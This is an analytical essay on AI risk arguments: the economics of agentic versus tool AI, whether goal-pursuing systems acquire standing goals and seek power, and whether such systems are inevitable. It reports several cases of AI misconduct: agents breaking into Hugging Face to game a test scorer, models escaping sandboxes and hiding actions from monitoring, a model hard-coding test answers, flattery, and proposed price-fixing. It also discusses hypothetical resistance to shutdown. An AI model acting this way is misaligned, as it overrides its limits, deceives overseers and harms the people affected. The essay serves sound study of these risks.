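Here K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers, N is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of workers each agent is equivalent to. The exponent α is 0.35, so doubling the effective workforce raises output by about 57 per cent if nothing else changes. The number of human workers grows by less than 1 per cent a year in both worlds. The number of agents can grow much faster, because it depends on investment in computing hardware, which gets cheaper every year.

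AI also speeds up research, which raises A. In Tool World, AI makes each human researcher 10 to 90 per cent more productive, while in Agent World, AI agents join the human researchers. New ideas get harder to find as knowledge grows, so keeping up the pace takes increasing research effort.

Nobody knows the right values for the numbers that describe AI, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different combinations of them. For example, he varied ω from 1 to 10 and the share of output that goes into new computing hardware from 0.3 to 10 per cent.

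| | Average growth a year | Median growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| No further AI | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% |

On average, Agent World's output in 2045 is 3.55 times that of Tool World. A few runs with explosive growth raise this average considerably. If both worlds grew at their median rates for twenty years, Agent World's output would be only about 1.7 times as large, which is still a large difference.

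The result depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing hardware can support. Sytsma varies this number a thousandfold and calls it highly speculative, with no direct evidence. The share of output invested in computing and the agents' skill at research also matter a lot. In about 2 per cent of runs, Tool World grows slightly faster because the agents are inefficient and short of computing power. Most of Agent World's advantage appears once agents make up more than 90 per cent of the research workforce.

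Sytsma says that Agent World's lead is unsurprising, since the model defines Tool World as an economy limited by the growth of its human population. The model assumes that tools never replace a worker, so it can't test premise 3. It may also underestimate tools, because in the model they raise output only by speeding up research. It has no separate term for a support worker who solves 15 per cent more problems an hour with suggested replies, or for a programmer who writes more code with code completion.

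Other assumptions favour agents. Sytsma assumes that agents are safe and can fully replace human workers, and that the economy adjusts without mass unemployment or political resistance. He notes that studies of current AI suggest it complements human labour, in which case Agent World would grow more slowly.

He also estimates that the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the economy's 2025 output to make up for its slower growth, depending on how much people dislike risk. He considers this a fairly low threshold if tools would prevent a catastrophe, although the figure leaves out any growth after 2045. But a single company or country can't capture most of that benefit. If it gives up agents while others use them, it takes the full loss in growth and still faces the danger.

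### How much paid work each kind of system covers

Tests based on real jobs show more directly how much AI can do without a person in charge. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark, tests AI on self-contained professional tasks, such as producing a report or a spreadsheet. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses whole freelance projects.

A tool could suit tasks like those in GDPval, where a person has already decided what the document is for, the AI produces it, and the person decides what to do with it. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect better scores on such tests to go with greater usefulness in real work. But they find the tasks in both benchmarks well defined and relatively self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole profession from start to finish. The tests mostly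 leave out deciding which report to write and noticing later that it was the wrong one.

The Remote Labor Index contains 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, or $600 each on average, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Human judges compare the AI's work on each project with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

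When the benchmark came out, the best agent managed 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5 per cent. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8.3 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8 per cent, or about 38 projects, for Claude Fable 5. (The Decoder gives 16.1 per cent for Fable 5.) The newer models also ran in better agent programs, so not all of the improvement came from the models.

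Professionals completed all 240 projects with the software they normally use, so a person with tools still does better than an agent alone on most of this work. For now, demand for agents in freelance work therefore depends on a minority of projects and on the agents' low price. This doesn't refute premise 3, which is about AI that matches a competent professional.

An agent that usually fails can still be worth trying first if somebody checks its work. Suppose a run costs $20, a person can reliably tell for $60 whether the result is good enough, and a failed attempt is useless. A freelancer charges $600 for an average project, so the employer breaks even if the agent succeeds about 13 per cent of the time. At a success rate of 2.5 per cent, trying the agent first would lose $65 per project. At 15.8 per cent, it would save about $15.

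## Whether the ability to pursue goals brings goals of its own

An employer who gives an agent a $600 freelance project wants it to keep working until the project is finished and then stop. Premise 4 is only that a system with goal-directed capability will pursue goals when people use it, as the agent does while working on the project. Many writers on AI risk also expect such a system to have goals nobody gave it and to resist people who try to change them.

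### Three claims

Three claims are easy to confuse. The capability claim is that a system can pursue a goal somebody gives it. The assignment claim is that it pursues that goal for as long as it has the assignment. The standing-goal claim is that it has goals it would keep even if they conflicted with its instructions.

Suppose the house-finder has been searching for three weeks when the client writes that she has decided to rent. Its work so far is evidence for the capability and assignment claims but not for the standing-goal claim, because a system with its own goal of getting her to own a house would have behaved the same as one that did whatever she asked. After her message, the system that does what she asks would stop searching for houses, while the one with its own goal might keep sending them or leave the best rentals off its list.

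The four kinds of work in the earlier sections directly support only the capability and assignment claims. Customers pay for a system that can deal with obstacles such as failed tests, missing floor areas, lost wallets and misleading press releases. No customer needs the system to keep pursuing a task after they cancel it, and most would pay to prevent that.

But some standing goals are useful, so the dispute is about the ones that nobody intended. For example, a support agent should refuse to give any customer another customer's address, however they phrase the request.

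The assignment claim follows quite easily from the capability claim. If a system can bring about an outcome and a customer sets it to work on that outcome, it will usually pursue it. The main exception is a customer who uses a capable planner only for advice, in which case the person and the software pursue the outcome together. So premise 4, as stated, is fairly safe, but the standing-goal claim needs a separate argument.

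### Long tasks and wanting

Nate Soares thinks ability and goals are very closely linked. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, the post that prompted the forecast about novels, he says that an AI "wants" an outcome in the behaviourist sense if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many obstacles. This definition doesn't involve feelings. People wouldn't say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might start to talk about its goals if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in.

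Soares argues that long tasks take place in a large world that the planner can only partly see, so things will go wrong that no plan allowed for. A system that responds to each surprise by pursuing something else will miss its original target. To succeed reliably, it has to keep returning to that target, which is what Soares means by wanting. He therefore thinks it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, for AI to get good at long tasks without showing more of this behaviour.

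Soares has argued elsewhere that a complete plan would be far too big to write out in advance, so people could not avoid this problem by having the AI write one at the start and following it themselves. If a laboratory runs 20 experiments one after another, each with 10 possible results, a complete plan would have to cover 10²⁰ possible sequences of results. A reasoner that waits for each result has to think about only 20 results. Useful long-term work therefore needs something that keeps reasoning as the results come in.

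The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which was still the Singularity Institute when Karnofsky criticised it, applies the same argument to AI that far surpasses people. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, solving problems over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior". Doing so requires general skill at anticipating and adapting to obstacles, and a disposition to keep going without getting distracted. MIRI's example is the chess program Stockfish, which changes its tactics whenever the opponent interferes but keeps the same aim and can't be persuaded to go easy.

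MIRI then extends the argument to people who interfere. If an AI's goal is to move a ball up a hill, a person standing in the way is an obstacle, just as a wall would be. Switching the AI off is also an obstacle, because the ball would then be less likely to reach the top. So is changing the AI's goal, because the AI would judge the change by its present goal and count a future self with a different goal as a bad result.

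Stockfish is an awkward example for this last step. It does nothing to stop someone from closing it in the middle of a game, because it models only the pieces and the rules. A tenacious system can resist being shut down only if its model of the world includes the off switch. A human-level AI worker's model would include it, since a competent employee knows that the employer can cancel a project.

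The goal also has to be one that being switched off would frustrate. Suppose the house-finder estimates a 90 per cent chance of finding a good house if it keeps searching, and the client tells it to stop. If its goal is for her to own an underpriced house, continuing is worth 0.9 and stopping is worth 0. If its goal is to carry out her current instructions, continuing is worth 0 and stopping is worth 1. The house-finder would therefore make opposite choices in the two cases, even with the same predictions and planning ability.

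Some experimental evidence links adaptability to success at longer tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports a correlation of 0.95 between agents' scores on a simple adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, and their scores on SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks. These results are preliminary, and they concern a skill, so they don't show whether an agent would hold on to its original goal after somebody changed it.

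### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Soares in the comments. Suppose a system is good at answering "which action would maximise the expected amount of X?" To test whether it wants X, Christiano suggests asking it the same question about Y. If it answers just as well, it may simply be good at working out the consequences of actions.

A language model asked how to achieve X will suggest ways around the obstacles, and if somebody connects it to the right tools it will often achieve X. By Soares's definition it wants X. But then the person who writes the prompt decides what it wants, and can change that by writing a different prompt. Christiano points out that arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. He thinks the case for danger gets most of its force from combining two statements:

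1. If an AI achieves a long task, the overall system wanted the result.
2. If an AI wants something, it will undermine tests and safety measures.

The first claim is true by definition if "want" means pursuing an outcome despite obstacles. The second claim is plausible only if "want" means having a standing goal. The argument works only if "want" means the same thing in both claims.

A commenter who largely agreed with Soares replied that the definition of wanting shouldn't include a lack of control. The commenter proposed first establishing that ability at long tasks goes with wanting, and then arguing separately about whether people will be able to see and control what future systems want. That is a sensible way to use the words, but it leaves the standing-goal claim unsupported until somebody makes the separate argument.

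Soares is right that an AI can't succeed at long tasks without being persistent. A later review of his post notes that language models don't try hard to achieve long-term goals, which pleases people worried about AI but disappoints investors who want an AI that can found and run a company. If developers fix the investors' problem, they also remove the reassurance. The lack of drive in early language models was therefore weak evidence about how later ones would behave.

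Christiano is right that persistence on an assigned task doesn't establish a standing goal. But he thinks a system that earns high reward in many different settings is particularly likely to want reward, or something that consistently accompanied reward in training. He expects this tendency to grow with general competence, and thinks it has little to do with long tasks in particular.

How developers train a system for long tasks could also affect what it aims for. Another commenter imagined training an AI for a six-month project by having a person rate each hour of its work on how promising it looked. Working full-time, the system would get about 1,000 ratings instead of a single result at the end. It might then learn to please the rater each hour, with no aim that lasts for six months. The commenter admitted it was unclear how much worse such a system would perform. The rater may give a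 low score to an action that looks pointless but helps in month five.

### The wedding planner

Katja Grace doubts that the kind of goal-directedness customers pay for leads to a struggle for control. In her essay on the case for AI risk, she accepts that an agent which always maximised one utility function would often have a reason to control everything that affected its score. An agent whose goal is to make everything red and one whose goal is to make everything a cube could agree to make red cubes, but they would still compete for the energy to make them.

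No physical system can do all the calculation that perfect maximisation requires. Grace uses "pseudo-agent" for a system that pushes towards a goal without being a maximiser. Her examples range from a thermostat, to one that also controls the windows, to a system that keeps a room at 68 degrees by upgrading the house, paying for research and building a mining empire. "Weak pseudo-agents" make an outcome much more likely in their usual surroundings but don't look for strange new ways to achieve it. For instance, she thinks a huge collection of if-then rules could reliably tidy a house without any tendency to become more of a maximiser.

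Grace's best illustration, from the talk *Will AI end everything?* (2023), is a couple who hire a wedding planner. They want the planner to choose the flowers and the music, but not to repair the family's relationships so that the seating plan works better. Grace concludes that economic forces push against both having no agency and having a great deal of it.

The couple's choice might look like this, in points:

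| Planner | Improvement to the wedding | Harm to the couple | Harm to others | Value to the couple | Value to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a checklist | 10 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Solves problems within the job | 15 | 3 | 4 | 12 | 8 |
| Does whatever would help | 17 | 9 | 10 | 8 | −2 |

The couple hire the planner who solves problems within the job, although the checklist would be slightly better for everyone overall. Grace likewise argues that markets will probably produce more agency in AI than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on other people, but she sees no reason to expect a very high degree of agency.

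One listener thought the example was misleading. People dislike planners who exceed their role because such planners usually do the extra work badly. A couple who knew that their planner was also excellent with money and family quarrels might ask for much broader help. If the unrestricted planner's harm to the couple in the table fell from 9 points to 4, that planner would be worth 13 points to them and they would switch. Demand for narrow roles may therefore shrink as AI improves.

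Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that the danger depends largely on how difficult the objective is. They agree that an AI can drive a car from one place to another without being dangerous. But some objectives, such as preventing all diseases, are so difficult that humanity as a whole can't currently achieve them. A system that reliably achieves such an objective must, almost by definition, find new and strange ways to do it. They think most of these ways include steps such as acquiring resources or manipulating people.

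Jenner and Treutlein expect people to keep choosing harder objectives, partly because of competition. If one political party uses AI to place election advertisements, for example, the other party will find it harder to win and will need a more capable system. Grace would answer that customers stop when the side effects get too bad. Jenner and Treutlein reply that customers might not notice the side effects, or that safety methods might work up to some level of ability and then fail suddenly. They admit that they rely on "fuzzy intuitions" about how difficult the relevant objectives are.

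For the work in premise 1, Grace's argument is stronger than Jenner and Treutlein's reply. Competent people already settle insurance claims and fix tax reports using known methods, and an AI that does these jobs about as well as they do can use the same methods. The reply applies mainly to AI that goes well beyond human level. But it can also apply to ordinary jobs, as when Claude Opus 4.6 proposed price-fixing to the operators of rival vending machines in a simulation.

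### Pressure towards consistency

Grace's weak pseudo-agents might become more strongly goal-directed. According to coherence arguments, a system with inconsistent preferences has a reason to make them more consistent. Suppose an agent that trades houses prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1,000 to exchange a house for one it prefers. If it starts with A, it will pay to exchange A for C, then C for B, then B for A. After these three trades, it owns A again and has spent $3,000.

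An agent that noticed its preferences were inconsistent would have a reason to change them, and developers who trained it to make a profit would push it in the same direction. Under standard assumptions in decision theory, an agent with fully consistent preferences acts as if it maximised the expected value of a single utility function. Pressure towards consistency therefore seems to push agents towards becoming the maximisers that Grace thinks customers won't buy.

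The pressure may not have this effect. Grace gives the example of an agent that prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices the conflict between oranges and pears and decides to value them equally. It now values bananas, oranges and pears equally, but it still prefers apples to bananas and pears to apples, so its preferences are still circular. She guesses that most repairs would work better than this one, but a series of repairs by a confused system needn't end in a sensible goal.

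The strength of the pressure also matters. The house trader loses money only if somebody offers it the right trades in the right order, and a collection of if-then rules may include none that would make it examine its own preferences. How fast a given system would become more consistent is an empirical question. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is also sceptical of the argument that training would eliminate every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility, though he assumes in his own model that agents do maximise it.

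Even complete consistency wouldn't settle the standing-goal claim, because consistency doesn't determine what an agent wants. A house-finder that always carries out its client's current instructions can be completely consistent.

A commenter on Soares's post observed that people let many of their wants come and go without trying to preserve them. Someone may start a business making apple pies while it is profitable and close it when it isn't, without ever wanting the business to survive for its own sake. Another commenter replied that the owner probably wanted money, status or a way to provide for a family, and that those wants do last. If AI is like people in this way, its assigned goals could be easy to change while some deeper aim stays in place.

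### Unintended goals from training

Such an aim could come from training. Reinforcement learning can't distinguish between two goals that lead to the same actions. Suppose developers train the house-finder on 1,000 searches, and no client cancels. "Get the client a house" and "do what the client currently asks" earn the same score, so the system could learn either.

If the developers add 20 searches in which the client cancels in writing, the first goal scores badly on those 20 and training pushes against it. But "get the client a house unless she cancels in writing" still fits every example, and that goal will cause trouble only when a client cancels by phone. More varied training rules out more of the wrong goals, but the developers have to think of the right variations.

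*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes two examples of what researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In a simple game, an agent learned to open chests with keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees as fast as possible where they were plentiful, then destroyed the forests in new places.

The score itself can also be wrong. Developers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another was supposed to stack a red brick on a blue one, and its score depended on the height of the red brick when the agent let go. It learned to stand the red brick on end and let it fall over.

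Soares's second claim depends on this possibility. He says that an AI that pursues targets well enough to succeed in training needn't want what its developers trained it for. He compares this to aliens watching early humans, who might have concluded that humans were trying to pass on their genes. The invention of birth control showed that people wanted other things, such as good meals and company, which had tended to lead to descendants. Soares says he gives even less argument for this claim than for his first. MIRI uses the same comparison and adds the taste for sugar and fat, which led people to nourishing food until they invented junk food.

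The comparison with evolution shows that a process which selects for one thing can produce creatures that want another, but not how often this happens or how much the two will differ. MIRI itself notes that deep learning finds solutions much less randomly than natural selection does, and developers, unlike evolution, can inspect their product and retrain it.

Grace expects that if developers train AI to have human goals, its goals will be close to human ones. Software that learns to draw faces from photographs gets the whole pattern about right and almost never leaves out the nose, and she suggests that AI might learn values in the same way. She makes an exception for a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended values until it is free to act on others, because its goals could be almost anything.

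Thorstad doubts that the known cases of misgeneralisation are a good guide to advanced AI, since many involve very simple systems. A language model has learned from text about nearly every area of human life and can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests is a mistake. He asked GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

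This is decent evidence that the model understands the request, but weaker evidence about how a system would act. MIRI objects that an AI can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without having human values. In a mild example, an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users, though the model could presumably have explained why OpenAI's guidelines discouraged flattery. Thorstad would answer that flattery is far from catastrophic, and that nobody has shown that such errors grow as models become more capable.

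### Evidence from 2026

The maze experiment by Arghal and colleagues resembles the game with keys and chests, but it used a language model. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts when there was no door to unlock. The researchers changed only the maze, not the stated goal, so the result is good evidence that the model had a tendency its instructions didn't explain.

The model may have taken the useless key in case it turned out to be useful, so its taking the key isn't evidence of a standing goal. It usually ignored the key, and the researchers didn't tell it to leave the key alone. A stronger test would tell the model that keys are worthless and forbid it to collect them. If the model had taken keys because it misunderstood the maze, it should then stop. If it kept going out of its way for keys in many kinds of maze, despite clear instructions, that would look much more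 like a standing goal.

In a much more serious case in July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI security test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report from METR and Redwood Research, found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could get a passing score.

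The incident supports part of each side's view. The agents persisted past obstacles, as Soares would predict, and they treated the limits in their instructions as one more obstacle. This counts against the idea that people can control an AI's goal by changing the prompt, because the prompt had already told the agents to use only one method. But Christiano had also predicted that highly trained systems might want reward or something closely tied to it, and a passing score fits that description.

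In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, adds that agents often helped one another even when this didn't particularly benefit their own task. They might have had a lasting disposition to help other agents. The behaviour might also have come from training, since a researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate in certain cases, or the agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. The investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern, so it can't establish that the agents had a goal that would have lasted beyond the test.

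### From having goals to seeking power

If some systems acquire standing goals, the danger argument still needs a reason to think they would seek power. The usual reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that things such as money, information and staying in operation are useful for a very wide range of goals.

Thorstad separates three claims that people often treat as one. The weakest is that power would help agents achieve many different goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would therefore pursue power. The strongest, which the danger argument needs, is that they would pursue it so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded.

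An agent with several goals can accept that power is useful and still not pursue it. Carlsmith writes that an agent with problematic objectives will generally have an incentive to gain power "other things equal", but Thorstad argues that other things aren't equal for most agents we know. Money would help him with many of his aims, yet he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people.

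An AI whose goals were slightly wrong, such as one that valued people drinking green tea a little too much, would be misaligned but would have no reason to overthrow anyone. Thorstad thinks an AI would have such a reason only if it cared far too little about human disempowerment, or so much about something else that an achievable amount of it outweighed the harm. He finds that neither the informal arguments nor the best-known mathematical proofs show that such AIs are likely.

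Tarsney defends part of the idea. He considers what an agent that maximises expected utility would do if we knew nothing about its goals. He represents this ignorance by picking its utility function at random, in a way that favours no outcome over any other. Suppose one path lets the agent choose between outcomes A and B, while another leads only to C. Each of the three is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the agent prefers the first path with probability two-thirds. More generally, if one path offers a choice of n outcomes and the other offers m different ones, the agent prefers the first with probability n/(n + m), so in this simple sense most goals favour having more options.

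The prediction becomes unreliable when the paths are harder to compare. Suppose there are five outcomes, A to E. The safe path offers a sure choice between A and B. The risky path gives a 60 per cent chance of a free choice among A, B, C and D, and a 40 per cent chance of ending up with E. If each goal is to get one particular outcome, the risky path is better for three of the five goals. If each goal is to avoid one particular outcome, the safe path is better for one goal and the paths are equally good for the other four. We can't tell which path an agent would consider more powerful without knowing something about its goals.

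Tarsney proves that this limit is general. No measure of power that is useful for most goals can rank every set of options. He concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may not predict much. It predicts more when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. For example, a path that guaranteed a free choice among all five outcomes would be at least as good as any other, whatever the agent wanted.

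His result also depends on treating the agent's goals as random, whereas developers try to choose them. He writes that it is unclear whether undesirable tendencies will be hard to train out of AI agents. The agent in his model is a perfect maximiser, so the result applies less clearly to Grace's pseudo-agents.

Power also takes time to acquire, so it is worth more to an agent whose goal extends far into the future. Grace observes that a person who cares most about winning their current timed chess game shouldn't spend the time collecting resources to invest in better chess. A support agent whose goal ends with the conversation is in a similar position. An agent with ten years to make a company as profitable as possible has much more use for money and influence.

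## How close to inevitable goal-pursuing AI is

Premise 5 is that developers who can build goal-pursuing systems will build them. Whether that makes such systems nearly inevitable depends on how much this forecast covers and whether anyone tries to prevent them.

### Three forecasts

The most modest forecast is that some goal-pursuing systems will exist. In 2026, this is already true for goals that people assign. Copies of Claude translated Bun into Rust, and a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to get a passing score. None was a human-level worker, but they worked towards an outcome and changed course when something went wrong.

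A bolder forecast is that goal-pursuing systems will do most of the work that AI does. Whether this comes true may depend on whether we count tasks or spending. Suppose a company's spam filter sorts a million emails a day for $100, while its agents complete 200 jobs for $4,000. The agents do 0.02 per cent of the tasks but account for 98 per cent of the spending. Nobody yet knows what share goal-pursuing systems will have across the whole economy by either measure.

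Premise 5 is about what developers choose to build, so it gives little support to the boldest forecast, that AI systems will have standing goals nobody intended.

It is easy to predict that some such system will exist, because that takes only one willing developer. If each of n developers independently has a chance p of building one, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 20 developers each have a 20 per cent chance of building a goal-pursuing AI, the chance that at least one does is about 99 per cent. But on average only four of the 20 would build one, so this is no reason to expect such systems to dominate. The calculation assumes that the developers decide independently, which would not be true if a law bound all 20.

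### If nobody prevents it

Arguments from incentives usually describe what developers will do if nobody stops them, which doesn't make the outcome inevitable. To turn such an argument into an unconditional forecast, we also have to estimate how likely somebody is to try to stop them and how well the attempt would work.

Suppose goal-pursuing systems have a 95 per cent chance of doing most AI work if nobody makes a serious attempt to prevent it, and a 40 per cent chance if somebody does. If the chance of a serious attempt is 25 per cent, the overall chance is

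0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 81%

The numbers are invented, but someone who accepted them could be almost certain about the incentives and still have real doubts about the outcome.

### Why developers build agents

Carlsmith gives two reasons, besides the usefulness of planning, to expect strong incentives to build AI that plans. First, the cheapest way to automate a job may produce a planner even if the job doesn't need one. Most useful tasks may have little training data, so developers might do best to train one system that learns new tasks quickly and then adapt it to each task. Training planners in varied environments could be the best way to get such a system. Second, planning could arise as an unintended by-product of training.

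In 2021 he put the chance of strong incentives at 80 per cent, assuming the systems were feasible. Together with his 65 per cent for feasibility, this gives a 52 per cent chance of both by 2070. But the 80 per cent is for systems that outperform the best people at tasks such as scientific research or political strategy, and also understand what follows from gaining power. An agent that handles insurance claims as well as a competent employee needn't do either, so the 80 per cent isn't an estimate of premise 5.

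Most of his remaining 20 per cent comes from the possibility that planning and strategic awareness aren't that useful, because collections of specialised systems could do the work without them. But such a collection, like Drexler's services, could still plan as a whole.

Carlsmith also listed as a reason for doubt that AI systems at the time mostly didn't plan. That reason has since weakened, as companies now openly advertise agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that laboratories build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. It quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year. Google announced a feature that learns a task from a single demonstration and then plans similar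 ones. Sales announcements like these are good evidence of what companies wanted to sell, but not of what customers got.

Nobody seems to have measured the incentive well. AI Impacts' *How large are economic incentives for agentic AI over tool AI?* gives only a one-sentence answer, that agentic systems "appear likely to often be commercially desirable".

Competition adds to the pressure. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. RAND's comparison of two economies and Kokotajlo's argument about competition, described above, are more general versions of the same worry.

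A good predictor is also easy to turn into an agent, and customers can do it themselves. A developer's decision not to build agents therefore isn't enough to prevent them unless customers also refrain or the developer can detect and block their attempts.

Agents can also help build their successors, which gives developers a reason to want them even if no customer buys one. In July 2025, according to *If Anyone Builds It*, two OpenAI researchers announced that they had used their latest agent to train a better version of itself. The employees' statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. This evidence all comes from the companies and their staff, and the target may not be met, but the evidence shows that the companies intend to use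 agents in their own work.

### What the market shows

Large companies are adopting agents, but it is less clear that they profit from them. McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up agents, compared with 27 per cent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. The answers are self-reported, and companies may mean very different things by "scaling up".

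Flat profits could mean that the benefits come later than the costs, or that agents save time that companies fail to turn into money, as when programmers write more code than their colleagues can review. For premise 5, orders matter more than profits at first, because developers build what customers order. But customers who see no benefit after several years will probably order less.

Investors seem to expect agents to replace some existing products. Shares in the software companies Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during trading on 30 November 2026, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The fall came shortly after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company was replacing outside software with its own where it could, and that Claude had sped up the work. The fall reflects investors' fears, but it is little evidence of whether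 an ordinary company without Anthropic's programmers could replace its outside software too.

Investors have also given developers a lot of money. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, more than any company before it. With that much capital, a developer can keep improving its agents for some time even if they don't yet pay for themselves.

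A better test of demand would compare the revenue from coding agents with the revenue from chat products. Total revenue doesn't separate the two, because one subscription often covers both. A programmer who subscribes to Claude might ask it questions and also have it rewrite part of a program.

### What slows adoption

Customers have good reasons to be careful. The online supplement describes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model that sometimes passed a programmer's tests by returning the expected answers instead of writing code that worked. Some users said it also hid the shortcut in a different file. A customer who can't trust the tests has to pay somebody to read the code, which reduces the saving. Unreliability didn't end demand in this case, though, and Anthropic went on to sell newer coding agents.

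Liability can make a company stop using agents for some jobs. The insurer in the earlier example could save $50 per claim by dropping its human check. If one unchecked claim in 2,000 led to a $200,000 loss, the average loss would be $100 per claim, so the insurer should keep the check. But if the customers bear the loss and can't recover it, the insurer still saves $50 per claim by dropping the check.

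Amodei wants the law to keep this pressure on companies. According to Mynavi News, he argues that a company should remain liable for harm it causes through lack of care, even if it followed the rules on AI. Liability is a weaker deterrent against extreme losses, because a company worth $5 million can't pay for $500 million of damage.

Some jobs may also be hard to train for. Rohin Shah, writing before today's language models, considered how to train an AI chief executive with reinforcement learning. The most direct method is to let the system run a company many times and reward it for good results. If each attempt lasted three years, 1,000 attempts would take 3,000 years of running companies. Simulated companies would be faster, but the system might learn to exploit the simulation. Shah expected developers to need some other method and pointed out that the resulting system might not be goal-directed.

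These obstacles affect the forecast about most AI work much more than the forecast that some agents will exist. A company can use agents for small bug fixes, where mistakes do little harm and are easy to find, long before it trusts them with its strategy.

### Choosing not to build them

Shah also sees hope in the economic argument. If AI will have goals because people choose to build it that way, they could instead build something else that does the same work. They wouldn't have that choice if mathematics guaranteed that every superintelligent system had goals, and could only try to make sure the goals were good.

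One of Shah's examples is a system that gets a new instruction from a person every day and plans only until the evening. Its goal would end with the job, like those of the hour-long services described earlier. People could therefore refuse to build systems with long-term goals and still build agents. Shah doesn't claim that such a system would be safe, since a powerful one could do a lot of harm in a day.

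But one developer's choice doesn't bind the others. Suppose two companies are each deciding whether to sell a risky kind of agent. The table gives the first company's profit in millions of dollars, and the second company is in the same position.

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 5 | 1 |
| Build | 8 | 4 |

Building earns a company $3 million more whatever its rival does, so both build and earn $4 million each, although both would earn $5 million if they held back. A fine of more than $3 million for building would make holding back the better choice for both companies. If the regulator catches only half of those who break the rule, the fine has to be more than $6 million. The companies' behaviour is therefore predictable if the payoffs stay the same, but a government can change them.

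ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that the United States would lose less of its lead in a slowdown than many people think. They assume that Chinese companies would overtake American ones, because no government can fine both sides. The article puts Chinese laboratories about 6 to 7 months behind, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work. They learn from American models, published ideas and methods that others have already shown to work. If American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would have about six months less progress to learn from.

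In the table, this would raise the $1 million that a company earns when it holds back alone, because its rival would also slow down. The company would still choose to build unless that figure rose above $4 million. ChinaTalk itself expects the United States to lose part of its lead if computing power or research methods are limited, and its estimates depend on how much Chinese laboratories gain by following.

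### The pauses of 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI down, which it said the world doesn't yet have. It didn't ask for a halt. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September.

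OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, after the Hugging Face incident. In September it stopped training its most capable models because one of them had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

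OpenAI relied on teams of AI agents to check the new defences meant to make it safe to train more agents. The agents found several ways out of their restricted environments, including through previously unknown flaws in widely used software. OpenAI then fixed the flaws and barred internet access during training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that an earlier review by METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

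In late September, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This came closer to stopping an agent than any other measure in 2026, but it applied to one model, and OpenAI resumed training its other frontier models within days.

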